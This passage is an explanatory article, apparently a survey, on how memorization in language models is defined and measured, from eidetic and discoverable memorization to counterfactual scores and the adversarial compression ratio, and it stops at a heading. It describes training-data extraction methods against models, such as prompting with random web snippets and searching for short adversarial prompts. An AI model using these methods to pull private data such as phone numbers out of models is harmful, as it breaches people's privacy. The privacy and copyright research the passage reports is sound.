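# How memorization in language models is defined and measured

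## Memorization as text that a prompt can draw out

A language model has memorized a training passage when it retains the passage in a form it can reproduce. Researchers agree that this happens, but *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) notes that they have no universally accepted definition of memorization. The amount a study finds depends on the definition it uses. The choice of definition also matters outside research, because a model that outputs a private person's phone number breaches that person's privacy, and one that outputs pages of a novel may infringe copyright. Litigants now frequently cite papers on memorization, according to *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026).

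A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens it assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the model to assign a high probability to the training text. To generate text, a program picks a next token, appends it and repeats. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the output varies. Researchers who test for memorization often split a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, prompt the model with the prefix, and compare its output with the suffix.

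Much training text comes from the web, where thousands of pages contain the same software license or quotation. Developers remove duplicates, but they often compare only whole documents or paragraphs, so shorter repeated passages remain. A text in the training data is called a member, and any other text is called a non-member. A member is not necessarily memorized, since models reproduce only part of their training data.

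Four strings bring out the differences between the definitions:

- a phone number that occurs in one training document;
- a famous quotation that occurs in thousands;
- the numbers from 1 to 100, in order;
- a sentence that somebody first wrote after the model's training had ended.

A model cannot have memorized the new sentence, so a sound definition should exclude it. The numbers are harder to classify, because a model that has learned to count can produce them without having memorized them.

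### Eidetic memorization

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) gave the first definition of memorization for large models in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (USENIX Security 2021). They studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Any usable model has to store the spelling of words, and GPT-2 also completes "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA" with a correct zip code. The researchers wanted to separate this kind of knowledge from unintended memorization.

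Their definition has two steps. A string $s$ of length $N$ is *extractable* if there is some prefix $c$ after which $s$ is the model's most likely continuation:

$$s \leftarrow \arg\max_{s':\,|s'|=N} f_\theta(s'\mid c)$$

Here $f_\theta(s'\mid c)$ is the probability that the model gives to the continuation $s'$ after $c$. Searching all long continuations for the most likely one is infeasible, so an ordinary decoding method, such as greedy decoding, replaces the search. A string is *k-eidetic memorized* if it is extractable and appears in at most $k$ training examples. For GPT-2, an example is one whole web page. The smaller $k$ is, the more likely the memorization is to be unintended and harmful, though no fixed value of $k$ marks where harm begins. GPT-2 can recite the MIT software license, but that license occurs thousands of times in its training data, so it is $k$-eidetic memorized only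 for a very large $k$.

The number $k$ counts the documents that contain a string, however often each document repeats it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted a random-looking string of 87 characters that occurred in only one document, but ten times within it. Another of their single-document strings occurred 311 times. In a test on web links listed in one document, GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. Training also went through the whole dataset about 12 times, so GPT-2 was trained on even the string with ten occurrences about 120 times. Although the word "eidetic" alludes to people who recall a thing after seeing it once, these results are not evidence that GPT-2 can do the same.

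To find memorized text, the team generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each. A third started from no prompt, a third from no prompt but with more randomness in the opening tokens, and a third from snippets of five to ten tokens of web text. They ranked each third by six measures and took 100 samples from each of the 18 rankings, which gave 1,800 candidates. They searched the web for each candidate by hand, and OpenAI checked the candidates against the training data. The two checks confirmed that 604 distinct samples, about a third of the candidates, contained verbatim training text. The best combination of prompting method and ranking measure reached 67%. News, log files and license notices were the largest groups, and 32 samples contained contact details, which in half the cases belonged to private individuals.

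The ranking mattered because high probability turned out to be a poor sign of memorization. Among the unprompted samples that GPT-2 rated most probable, only 9 of the 100 candidates contained memorized text. Much of the rest was text that any good model can easily predict, such as "I love you" repeated many times. GPT-2 also produced the numbers from 1 to 100 with high probability. The best combination used web snippets as prompts and compared GPT-2's probability for a text with the text's size after compression by zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. Text that GPT-2 predicts easily but zlib compresses poorly is a better candidate. The comparison is a practical repair outside the definition, and the need for it shows that the definition admits text its inventors did not want to count.

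The definition has a worse problem, described in a footnote. It allows any prefix, and many models will obey the prompt "Repeat the following sentence", so every string becomes extractable. According to the footnote, "Simple refinements of this definition do not solve the issue," because one could also ask the model to put a sentence into lower case. The team avoided such cases in its experiment by using only short prompts, but left the definition unchanged. The problem has grown with models trained to follow instructions. In a test by Cooper and colleagues, such models repeated unseen text as reliably as training text.

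The freedom to choose any prefix also makes a failed extraction inconclusive, because a better prompt might have worked. With greedy decoding, GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of π, but it continued "pi is 3.14159" with 799. Testing only the first prompt would have greatly underestimated how many digits the model had memorized.

### Prompting with the training data itself

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) replaced the open search for prompts with a fixed prompt taken from the training data. A string $s$ is *extractable with k tokens of context* if the training data contain $s$ preceded by some $k$-token string $p$, and the model produces $s$ from the prompt $p$ under greedy decoding. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789",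 the number is extractable with four words of context. Here $k$ is the length of the prompt and no longer refers to the number of documents, which this definition doesn't use.

Later papers call this property discoverable memorization. The definition largely rules out the "repeat" prompt, which now counts only if those words come directly before the string in the training data. Testing a passage takes one run of the model instead of an endless search for a prompt, but it requires access to the training data.

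The main experiment used GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and The Pile, the public 825-gigabyte text collection they were trained on. Testing every passage would have taken more than 30 years on one graphics processor, so Carlini, Lee and colleagues took samples. Because a uniform random sample would contain very few heavily duplicated passages, they balanced the main sample by length and duplication. For each length from 50 to 500 tokens, they drew 1,000 sequences from each duplication band (such as 6 to 8 copies, or 724 to 861), for a total of about 500,000 sequences. The model received all but the last 50 tokens of each sequence and had to produce those 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are about 25 words, more than a typical English sentence.

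A tenfold increase in model size raised the extractable share by 19 percentage points, and passages repeated more often in the training data were also more likely to be extracted. Longer prompts also drew much more text out of the same model. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. Some memorized text therefore comes out only when the tester already has a long piece of the original, which limits what outside attackers can extract but also makes models harder to audit.

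*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues that a longer prefix exposes more only where there is more memorization to uncover, and that lengthening the prompt alone can't extract an arbitrary text, as it could if a long prefix simply gave the answer away. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports that longer prefixes also expose more memorized text in newer models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Falcon families, tested with prefixes of 32 to 128 tokens.

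A model might complete a sequence correctly by predicting it, without having memorized it. To check for this, Carlini, Lee and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on a different collection of web text. The GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of the sequences correctly, and the GPT-2 model of similar size about 6%. GPT-2's correct completions were mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases, and larger GPT-2 models did not produce more of them. Most of GPT-Neo's correct completions must therefore come from memorization. The 6% is a rough estimate of how often prediction alone succeeds. It may be too high, because GPT-2's training data also came from the web and may have contained some of the same phrases.

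The balanced sample deliberately over-represents duplicates, so these percentages are not rates for The Pile as a whole. In a uniform sample, the largest model completed 7% of 1,000-token passages, compared with 2% for GPT-2. Carlini, Lee and colleagues estimate from such comparisons that GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model, had memorized at least 1% of The Pile.

The measured rate of memorization also depends on what counts as a match. Two training documents can share a prefix and then diverge, and the test counts only the continuation from the chosen document. For sequences with 100 copies, 15.8% of the outputs matched that continuation, while 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training data.

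Discoverable extraction has since become the most widely used working measure in industry and academia, according to *PrivacyGuard* (2025). Google's version uses a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens each, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) applied it to more than 700,000 training documents. That report and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) both found much lower memorization rates than those of Google's earlier models. *VaultGemma* (2025) detected no memorization in a model trained with differential privacy, which mathematically limits the influence of any single example.

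Measured rates are also low for open models. OLMo 2 32B, which has 32 billion parameters and public training data, completed 0.74% of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in the test by Cooper and colleagues. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three open models, including the newer OLMo 3 32B. They used sampling, not the greedy decoding of earlier tests, and found the true 50-token continuation in 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs, mostly for duplicated documents.

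So larger models memorize more within a family that shares its data and training method, but not reliably across families. Carlini, Lee and colleagues had already found an exception in the OPT family. Its developers had removed duplicates from its training data, which overlapped with The Pile but differed from it. The OPT model with 66 billion parameters completed a smaller share of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did.

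### What an outsider can extract

By 2022 the word "extractable" had two meanings. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) gave each its own name. A training text $x$ is *extractably memorized* if an adversary without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce $x$. It is *discoverably memorized* if the model produces $x$ when prompted with the prefix that precedes it in the training data. Some later papers still used "k-extractable" for the prefix test, which Satvaty and colleagues renamed "k-discoverable" to avoid confusion.

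Both definitions require $x$ to come from the training data, which the 2020 definition did not. They differ in what they assume the person writing the prompt knows. Extractable memorization describes the risk from someone without access to the training data, while discoverable memorization describes what a developer with the full dataset can find. The "repeat" prompt still meets the definition of extractable memorization whenever the person writing it can guess the text.

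Prefix tests and the attack on GPT-2 had produced estimates of memorization that differed by orders of magnitude. The tests suggested that many models had memorized around 1% of their training data, whereas the attack yielded about 600 confirmed samples from a model trained on 40 gigabytes of text. Nasr and colleagues considered two possible explanations. One was that prompts taken from the training data draw out far more memorized text than the attack's prompts did. The other was that the attack had also drawn out a great deal, but researchers could not confirm most of it by searching the web by hand.

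To decide between them, the team kept the same attack but changed how they checked the outputs. They prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, much as in the GPT-2 experiment. Because the developers had published the training data, a program could look up every output in a sorted index of it. An output counted as a success if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. They chose 50 because, in news articles written after the datasets existed, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

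A billion tokens of output from GPT-Neo 6B (the paper's name for GPT-J) contained 591,475 distinct 50-token strings from its training data. The count for a RedPajama model with 7 billion parameters was 2.9 million. These counts are not strictly comparable with the 604 samples from GPT-2, since the models differ and one long sample can contain many 50-token strings. Even so, they support the second explanation, that a simple attack already produced large amounts of training text and the main difficulty was verifying it.

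Nasr and colleagues then compared the two kinds of memorization on one model, GPT-Neo 6B, using sequences that the 2022 study had already tested:

| | Discoverable | Not discoverable |
|---|---|---|
| **Extractable** | 1,799 | 618 |
| **Not extractable** | 3,211 | 11,019 |

Of these sequences, 30.1% were discoverable and 14.5% extractable. The percentages apply to this test set and not to The Pile as a whole, but they show that access to the training data about doubled the number of sequences recovered, a much smaller increase than the earlier literature had implied. Surprisingly, the model produced the 618 sequences in the upper right corner when prompted with random snippets but not with their own prefixes, so the discoverable rate is not a strict upper limit on what an outsider can obtain. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the cause is greedy decoding, which produces only one continuation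 per prefix.

### Verdicts on the four strings

The phone number counts as 1-eidetic memorized, the most serious grade on the 2020 scale, if some short prompt makes the model output it. The prefix test is harder to pass because the model must produce the number from its own prefix under greedy decoding. Carlini, Lee and colleagues found that models rarely do this for text that occurs only once in the training data. The usual 50-token suffix makes the test harder still, since a phone number fills only a few tokens and one wrong word in the rest of the passage means failure. Under the 2023 definition, the number is extractable if a stranger can find a prompt that makes the model output it.

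The famous quotation is likely to pass every test, since duplication makes text easier both to discover and to extract. Most of the definitions classify both the quotation and the phone number simply as memorized. Only the eidetic definition distinguishes them, by giving the quotation a $k$ in the thousands, as it does the MIT license.

The numbers from 1 to 100 also count as memorized, given that they occur in the training data and the model recites them. Each research team used a step outside its definition to keep such text from distorting its results. The 2020 team used the comparison with zlib or a smaller model, the 2022 team used the GPT-2 baseline, and Nasr and colleagues filtered out highly predictable output, including lists of numbers.

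Because of a flaw in its wording, the 2020 definition counts the sentence written after training as 1-eidetically memorized by any model that repeats it on request. The sentence appears in zero documents, and zero is "at most $k$" for every $k$. The 2022 and 2023 definitions exclude the sentence because it is not in the training data, but they exclude it without examining the model. Suppose a model correctly completes the new sentence from its first half and completes a similar training sentence just as well. These definitions classify only the training sentence as memorized, even if the model would have completed it equally well without having seen it.

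## Memorization as the effect of one training example

To test whether a model completes a sentence because it saw that sentence in training, researchers can train another model without the sentence and compare the two. Definitions based on this comparison come from research on classifiers, which are models that assign a label such as "bird" to an input such as a photograph.

### Memorizing a label

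Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined label memorization for a training algorithm $A$ and a dataset $S$. The $i$-th example consists of an input $x_i$ and its label $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $h$ is the trained model and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without example $i$. The formula uses probabilities because training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters. If 95% of models trained with a blurred photograph of a plane label it correctly, and 15% of models trained without it do, the score is 0.80. An ordinary photograph of a plane scores near zero, because models label it correctly whether or not they were trained on it. Feldman suggests calling a label memorized when the score exceeds some fixed value, such as 0.5.

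The average memorization score over a dataset equals, in expectation, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. Image classifiers of the time often reached 95% to 100% on training data but only 50% to 80% on test data, so they had memorized many labels. In standard theory, memorization was a fault to avoid, and Feldman wanted to explain why the most accurate models did it.

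### Why accuracy might require memorization

A class is a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for example, covers many species, photographed close up, in foliage or in the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a large share of the data. Annotated image datasets show this long-tailed pattern. In any sample of $n$ examples, some subpopulations therefore contribute exactly one example. Feldman calls these examples singletons.

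The next premise is that the rest of the data does not reveal a singleton's label. If so, a model that gets the label right must have memorized it.

Memorizing the label of a subpopulation's only training example helps more when the subpopulation is more common. If the subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of all data, where $n$ is the number of training examples, learning the label lowers the error on future data by about $1/n$. If it makes up only $1/n^2$, the benefit is negligible. A learner that has seen one example cannot tell how common the subpopulation is, so it has to memorize the useless singletons to benefit from the useful ones. It even has to memorize some wrong labels, if the observed label is still the most likely to be correct. When a subpopulation has many other examples, the learner can infer the right label from them and has no reason to memorize a wrong one.

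Feldman turned this into a theorem about a simplified world of $N$ separate items, each standing for a subpopulation. The learner knows the list from which nature draws the items' frequencies, but not which item has which frequency. For items seen once, the theorem states:

$$\mathrm{err}(A)\;\ge\;\mathrm{opt}+\tau_1\cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons that } A \text{ gets wrong}],\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

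Here $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest error that any algorithm can achieve, and $\alpha$ is the frequency of an item. The chance of seeing an item exactly once in $n$ draws is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of an item seen exactly once. A model that gets the item's label wrong makes an error every time the item appears again. The full theorem adds similar terms for items seen twice, three times and so on.

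Feldman's numerical example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 items and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are singletons, and each one that the learner fails to fit adds at least $0.47/n$ to the error. Getting all of them wrong would add $0.17\times0.47$, or about 8 percentage points. A learner that guesses among ten classes is wrong nine times in ten, which gives Feldman's figure of about 7 points, on top of an unavoidable error of about 15%. With two classes, guessing adds 4 points. This result depends on the long tail, because if no items have frequencies near $1/n$, ignoring the singletons adds almost nothing to the error, however many there are.

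The theorem is false as stated. Assylbekov and Takhanov (2026), in *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting*, point out that $\tau_1$ depends only on how often the item itself occurred, while the learner also sees the counts of all other items, which can carry information about this item's frequency. In their smallest counterexample, with three items and three samples, the formula gives a penalty of 0.3317 for an error whose true penalty is 0.3302. In another family of examples, the overstatement grows exponentially with the sample size and reaches a factor of about 1,235 at 32 samples, so no constant factor can correct the formula. That family is artificial because the list of frequencies changes with the sample size, and both the claimed and the true penalty shrink to zero.

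Assylbekov and Takhanov's corrected bound replaces $\tau_1$ with the item's expected frequency given the whole sample. That frequency is positive for every item observed, so if no labels are wrong, failing to fit an example still always lowers accuracy. They leave open whether the Zipf conclusion holds for every learner. Their formulas imply that $\tau_1$ is correct on average over samples, so the figures of 7 and 4 points hold for a learner that guesses on all singletons. A learner that concentrates its errors in samples where singletons matter less could lose less accuracy.

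### The test on image classifiers

The theory predicts that some memorized training examples each improve accuracy on a few similar test examples. Feldman and Zhang tested this in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). Retraining without each example in turn would have taken millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples, so they instead trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and 4,000 each on two smaller datasets, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. Each model received a random 70% of the training data. For every example, they compared the models trained with it to those trained without it, so they could use the same set of models to score all the examples in a dataset.

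About 32% of ImageNet examples had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Some were outliers or had wrong labels, and others were correctly labeled but atypical. Removing all of the examples above this threshold lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, partly because a random 32% of the data also contains about a third of the memorized examples.

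The evidence from pairs of examples is stronger. Feldman and Zhang looked for training examples with a memorization score of at least 0.25 whose presence raised the chance of a correct answer on some test example by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet. The pairs included 1,462 test examples, 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of these were paired with only one training example. On CIFAR-100, removing the training examples in such pairs cut overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss was on the test examples in the pairs, where accuracy dropped from 72% to 45%. Some of the effect is an artifact, since the pairs with the strongest influence were mostly near-duplicate photographs or shots from one series. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker influence, and most of those showed similar objects in different pictures. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with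 little variety, had only 35 pairs, as the theory suggests.

For photographs, these results support the premises about rare subpopulations. For language, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites a study by Zheng and Jiang that supports the theory, but the survey notes that the theoretical settings may not apply to more typical datasets.

### From labels to whole examples

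A label can be a single word, and a model can memorize it without storing the photograph or document it belongs to. Feldman's argument therefore does not explain why a language model would store text word for word. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, extended it to the contents of examples. In one of their tasks, every example is a string of $d$ bits from some cluster. Each cluster fixes the bits at a few positions, and the rest are random. A learner that has seen one member of a cluster cannot tell which bits are fixed, so to recognize later members it must keep most of the string, including the irrelevant bits. They proved that, for some tasks, any learner close to the best possible accuracy satisfies

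$$I(X;M\mid P)=\Omega(nd).$$

The model $M$ must reveal a constant fraction of all $nd$ bits of the training data $X$, even to an observer who already knows the distribution $P$ that the data came from. In a second task, a simplified version of next-word prediction, the model must contain almost all the information in a large subset of its training examples. The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for natural language. The theorem doesn't establish that anyone could extract the information efficiently.

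The amount a learner needs to memorize falls quickly as a cluster gains examples. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) showed that for clusters with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, a learner with $n$ examples needs to memorize about $d/n$ bits. For the bit-string task, the amount is about $d/2^{2n}$, so each further example divides it by four.

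Memorizing rare cases may also help a model handle new combinations of them. Zhou, Ma and Ge proved in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) that a linear model can make correct predictions for combinations of features that never occurred in training, even if it saw those features only once. In small image experiments, networks that processed each image separately could also do this, unless strong regularization prevented them from memorizing.

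All of this theory concerns rare text. $I(X;M\mid P)$ does not count the MIT license, for example, because the license is so common that anyone who knows the distribution of web text already knows it. The theorems therefore do not show that models must memorize the texts they recite most readily.

### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted Feldman's definition to text. They wanted to separate the memorization of rare details from the memorization of common phrases, which earlier studies had filtered out by rules of thumb. The counterfactual memorization of a training document $x$ is

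$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}[M(A(S),x)]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}[M(A(S),x)],$$

where $S$ is a random subset of the training data and $M$ measures how well the trained model $A(S)$ predicts $x$. They used the share of tokens that the model ranks first when given the true text up to that point. Unlike in the prefix test, one wrong token does not spoil the rest. To estimate the score, they trained many models on random subsets and subtracted the average accuracy of the models that had not seen $x$ from that of the models that had.

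The experiment covered three collections: news articles (RealNews), general web pages (C4) and English Wikipedia. From each, Zhang and colleagues took about 2 million documents and trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters. Each model went through a random quarter of the documents 60 times. For any one document, about 100 models had seen it and 300 had not. Examples from the news collection show the range of scores:

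| Document | Score |
|---|---|
| Report printed entirely in capital letters | 0.65 |
| Recipe with a list of ingredients | 0.58 |
| News story about a Texas student's suspension | 0.28 |
| Notice about new stock options, written from a template | 0.036 |

A score of 0.65 means that training on the document raised the share of correct tokens by 65 percentage points. The highest-scoring documents mostly had unusual formats, such as tables, capitals and mixtures of languages, so a high score does not show that a text is sensitive. The stock notice scores low because the collection contains many others like it, so models predict it well without training on it. Some badly garbled documents also score low, because even the models trained on them fail to learn them.

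The models trained for 60 passes over the data, far more than is usual for large language models, so the absolute values are hard to apply to those models. Accuracy on unseen text began to fall after about five passes, while memorization kept growing with further training. Even so, 85% of the news documents never scored above 0.2.

### A quotation with 1,000 copies

Suppose 1,000 documents contain the same quotation and every model reproduces it perfectly. A model trained on a random quarter of the data, excluding one particular copy, is still trained on about 250 of the others. The chance that it is trained on none of them is $0.75^{999}$, or about $10^{-125}$. Models trained with and without that copy therefore predict the quotation equally well, so the copy's score is $1-1=0$.

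Zhang and colleagues saw this tendency among the roughly 38,000 news documents with near-duplicates, where the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. They regard this as an advantage, because the score is meant to ignore common text. But it is a serious gap for someone worried about a model reciting a copyrighted passage, because the score can be low for such a passage if the training data contains many copies of it.

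Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the gap directly. They further trained 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo 1.3B on random halves of a set of questions and answers. Most records were unique, but 100 came with four altered versions, each with one random token of the answer replaced. The score is the reduction in the model's loss, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. To test extraction, they gave the model the question and compared its answer with the true one using BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1.

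| Record | Counterfactual score | Overlap with true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1.41 | 0.07 |
| With near-duplicates | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The records with near-duplicates scored about a third as high as those without, but were about five times as extractable. Meeus and colleagues propose measuring the influence of every training record on the target, because near-duplicates then appear as several records with similarly large effects.

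Another remedy is to remove all copies together, which measures the effect of the text instead of the effect of one document. The quotation would then score high if models could not produce it without having seen it, but models can produce some texts they have not seen. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes an experiment with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers collected sequences that a model completed word for word, removed every training sequence that shared a run of $n$ tokens with them, and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed a fraction of the collected sequences. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar result for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after all exact copies of 1,000 memorized sequences were removed, although near-copies may have remained. Such sequences count as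 memorized under the prefix test when they are in the training data, even though a model can complete them without training on them.

### The cost of retraining

Hundreds of training runs are practical for a model with 112 million parameters but not for a large one. Fewer runs may be enough if only the ranking matters. Zhang and colleagues found that separate groups of 96 models ranked documents almost identically. *TRAP* (2026) shows that a single pair of models, trained in the same way on randomly split data, gives an estimate that is correct on average but noisy. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) borrows difference-in-differences from economics. It measures how much a model's performance on a text changes after training on it, and compares this with the change over the same period on text the model never trains on. This works only if performance on both would have changed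 in parallel without that training, and it gives an average for a group of texts rather than a score for each one.

Even with unlimited computing power, the score would describe a training procedure rather than a particular model, because it averages over models trained on different subsets from different random starting points. One of these models might reproduce a document that most of the others do not. A court therefore could not tell from the score alone whether a company's released model contains a certain novel. The prefix test is run on the released model itself.

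### Contextual memorization

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that the counterfactual comparison starts counting memorization too early. A model trained without a string $s$ may still be getting better at predicting it, because it is still learning the language. They therefore compare the model that trains on $s$ with the best result that a model without $s$ ever achieves. With $D$ as the training data, $D'$ as the same data without $s$, and $e$ as the number of passes completed, contextual memorization is

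$$\mathrm{mem}^{\mathrm{ctx}}(s,e)=\frac{\min_{e^*}\mathrm{loss}(M_{e^*}(D'),s)-\mathrm{loss}(M_e(D),s)}{\min_{e^*}\mathrm{loss}(M_{e^*}(D'),s)}$$

once the numerator is positive, and zero before that. Suppose that after five passes the loss on $s$ is 1.5 with $s$ in the training data and 2.0 without it. A counterfactual comparison at that point gives $(2.0-1.5)/2.0=0.25$. If the loss without $s$ later falls to 1.4, the contextual score after five passes is zero, because ordinary learning could have done better. Ghosh and colleagues prove that contextual memorization never begins before counterfactual memorization and never scores higher.

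The main experiments used models trained on artificial languages with known grammars, which rules out hidden copies of the test strings. In one experiment, Mistral-7B reached a fixed loss threshold first on the most frequent of three strings. The order was reversed under the contextual and counterfactual measures, because a frequent string shares more of its structure with the rest of the language and is easier for a model to predict without having seen it.

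They also found that by the time a model predicted new strings best, it had already memorized some training strings, and they conclude that some memorization is unavoidable. They base this conclusion on experiments with the training methods they tried and do not prove it. When they temporarily left out strings that the model had already learned, memorization fell while performance on new strings stayed the same or improved.

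The contextual measure takes as much computation as the counterfactual one, since in principle it requires retraining without each string. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this retraining by using an unseen string of similar frequency as a stand-in. This is reasonable in an artificial language, but natural sentences of equal frequency can differ greatly in difficulty.

### How the four strings score

Counterfactual memorization fits the case of the phone number best. Models that never saw the number can only guess its digits, so its score is high if the models trained on it learn it. However, the score must cover only the number's tokens, because a ten-token number can change the score of a 500-token document by at most 0.02.

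The famous quotation scores near zero when the experiment removes one document, because no single document matters much. Removing every copy probably gives a high score, since the model depends on having seen the quotation somewhere.

The sequence of numbers from 1 to 100 also scores near zero when one document containing it is removed, but this doesn't show whether the models count or recite one of the other copies. Removing every copy would distinguish the two. If a model still produced the sequence as well as before, that would be classified as learning under both the counterfactual and the contextual measure.

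The sentence written after training has no score, because the definitions apply only to training examples. The similar training sentence has a score of zero, because the model would have completed it equally well without having seen it.

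## Memorization as compression into a shorter prompt

The prefix test needs only one trained model, unlike a counterfactual score, but it tries only one prompt per passage. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure that also needs only one model but searches for the shortest prompt that makes it output a training text exactly. The text counts as memorized if that prompt is shorter than the text itself. The researchers had in mind copyright disputes, in which a court may have to judge a model whose owner has adjusted it to hide what it contains.

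### Complaints against the earlier definitions

According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, the prefix test finds too little memorization. A text fails the test even if it is the model's second most likely continuation. A developer can also make a model fail by instructing or tuning it to withhold a text that its parameters still hold. Extractable memorization counts too much, because the "repeat" prompt can make any training text count as memorized. Schwarzschild and colleagues also consider counterfactual memorization impractical for legal use, because measuring it requires retraining.

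They call the prefix test, which undercounts memorization, "very permissive", and extractable memorization, which overcounts it, "very restrictive". These labels are easy to misread, but they make sense from the point of view of a developer under investigation, who benefits from a test that finds too little.

They also reject the simpler test of measuring the probability the model assigns to a text. A developer could change the result by rescaling the model's probabilities, without changing its output under greedy decoding.

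### The adversarial compression ratio

For a model $M$ and a target text $y$, the adversarial compression ratio (ACR) is

$$\mathrm{ACR}(M,y)=\frac{|y|}{|x^*|},\qquad x^*=\arg\min_x |x|\ \text{ such that } M(x)=y.$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the target in tokens, $M(x)$ is the model's output for the prompt $x$ under greedy decoding, and $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that produces the target. If the shortest prompt for a 17-token target has 14 tokens, the ratio is $17/14\approx1.21$. A training text counts as memorized if its ratio exceeds a threshold $\tau(y)$. Satvaty and colleagues compare the idea to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string.

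Schwarzschild and colleagues set the threshold at 1. A stricter threshold is the ratio that an ordinary compression program achieves on the same text, and far fewer texts exceed it. They leave the choice of threshold to regulators and courts. In a later article, *Rethinking LLM memorization*, Schwarzschild (2024) adds that the ratio would be only one piece of evidence in a lawsuit.

The argument for the measure is that if a short prompt produces a longer text, the rest of the text must come from the model's parameters. But a prompt with fewer tokens may not contain less information. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each freely chosen prompt token can carry up to 15 bits. Each token of an English sentence carries far fewer bits for a model that knows English, because the earlier words make the later ones easier to predict. Fourteen arbitrary tokens can therefore hold more information than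 a 17-token sentence. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that a measure based on probabilities might be more natural, but they chose token counts because people without technical training can understand them.

### The search for the shortest prompt

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the team wrote a procedure called MiniPrompt to look for a short one:

1. Start with a prompt of five random tokens.
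2. Run an automated search over tokens, which changes the prompt to make the target more probable. Stop when the model outputs the target exactly, or after 200 rounds.
3. After a success, start again with a random prompt that is one token shorter. After a failure, start again with five more tokens and allow more rounds.
4. Finish when the next length to try has already failed, or is no shorter than a prompt that has already worked.

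For the 17-token target, the search might fail with 5 and 10 tokens, succeed with 15 and 14, and fail with 13. The next length would be 18, which is longer than prompts that already worked, so the search stops and 14 is the shortest length found. For a small model on one graphics processor, a search takes from a few minutes to about ten hours.

An imperfect search can only make the ratio too low. If it misses a 10-token prompt and finds one of 14 tokens, the measured ratio is 1.21 instead of 1.7. A ratio above 1 therefore stays above 1 if someone finds a shorter prompt, but a text with a ratio below 1 may still be compressible. This assumes that the prompt produces the target, which later turned out to be a weak point of the released code.

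### Which texts compress

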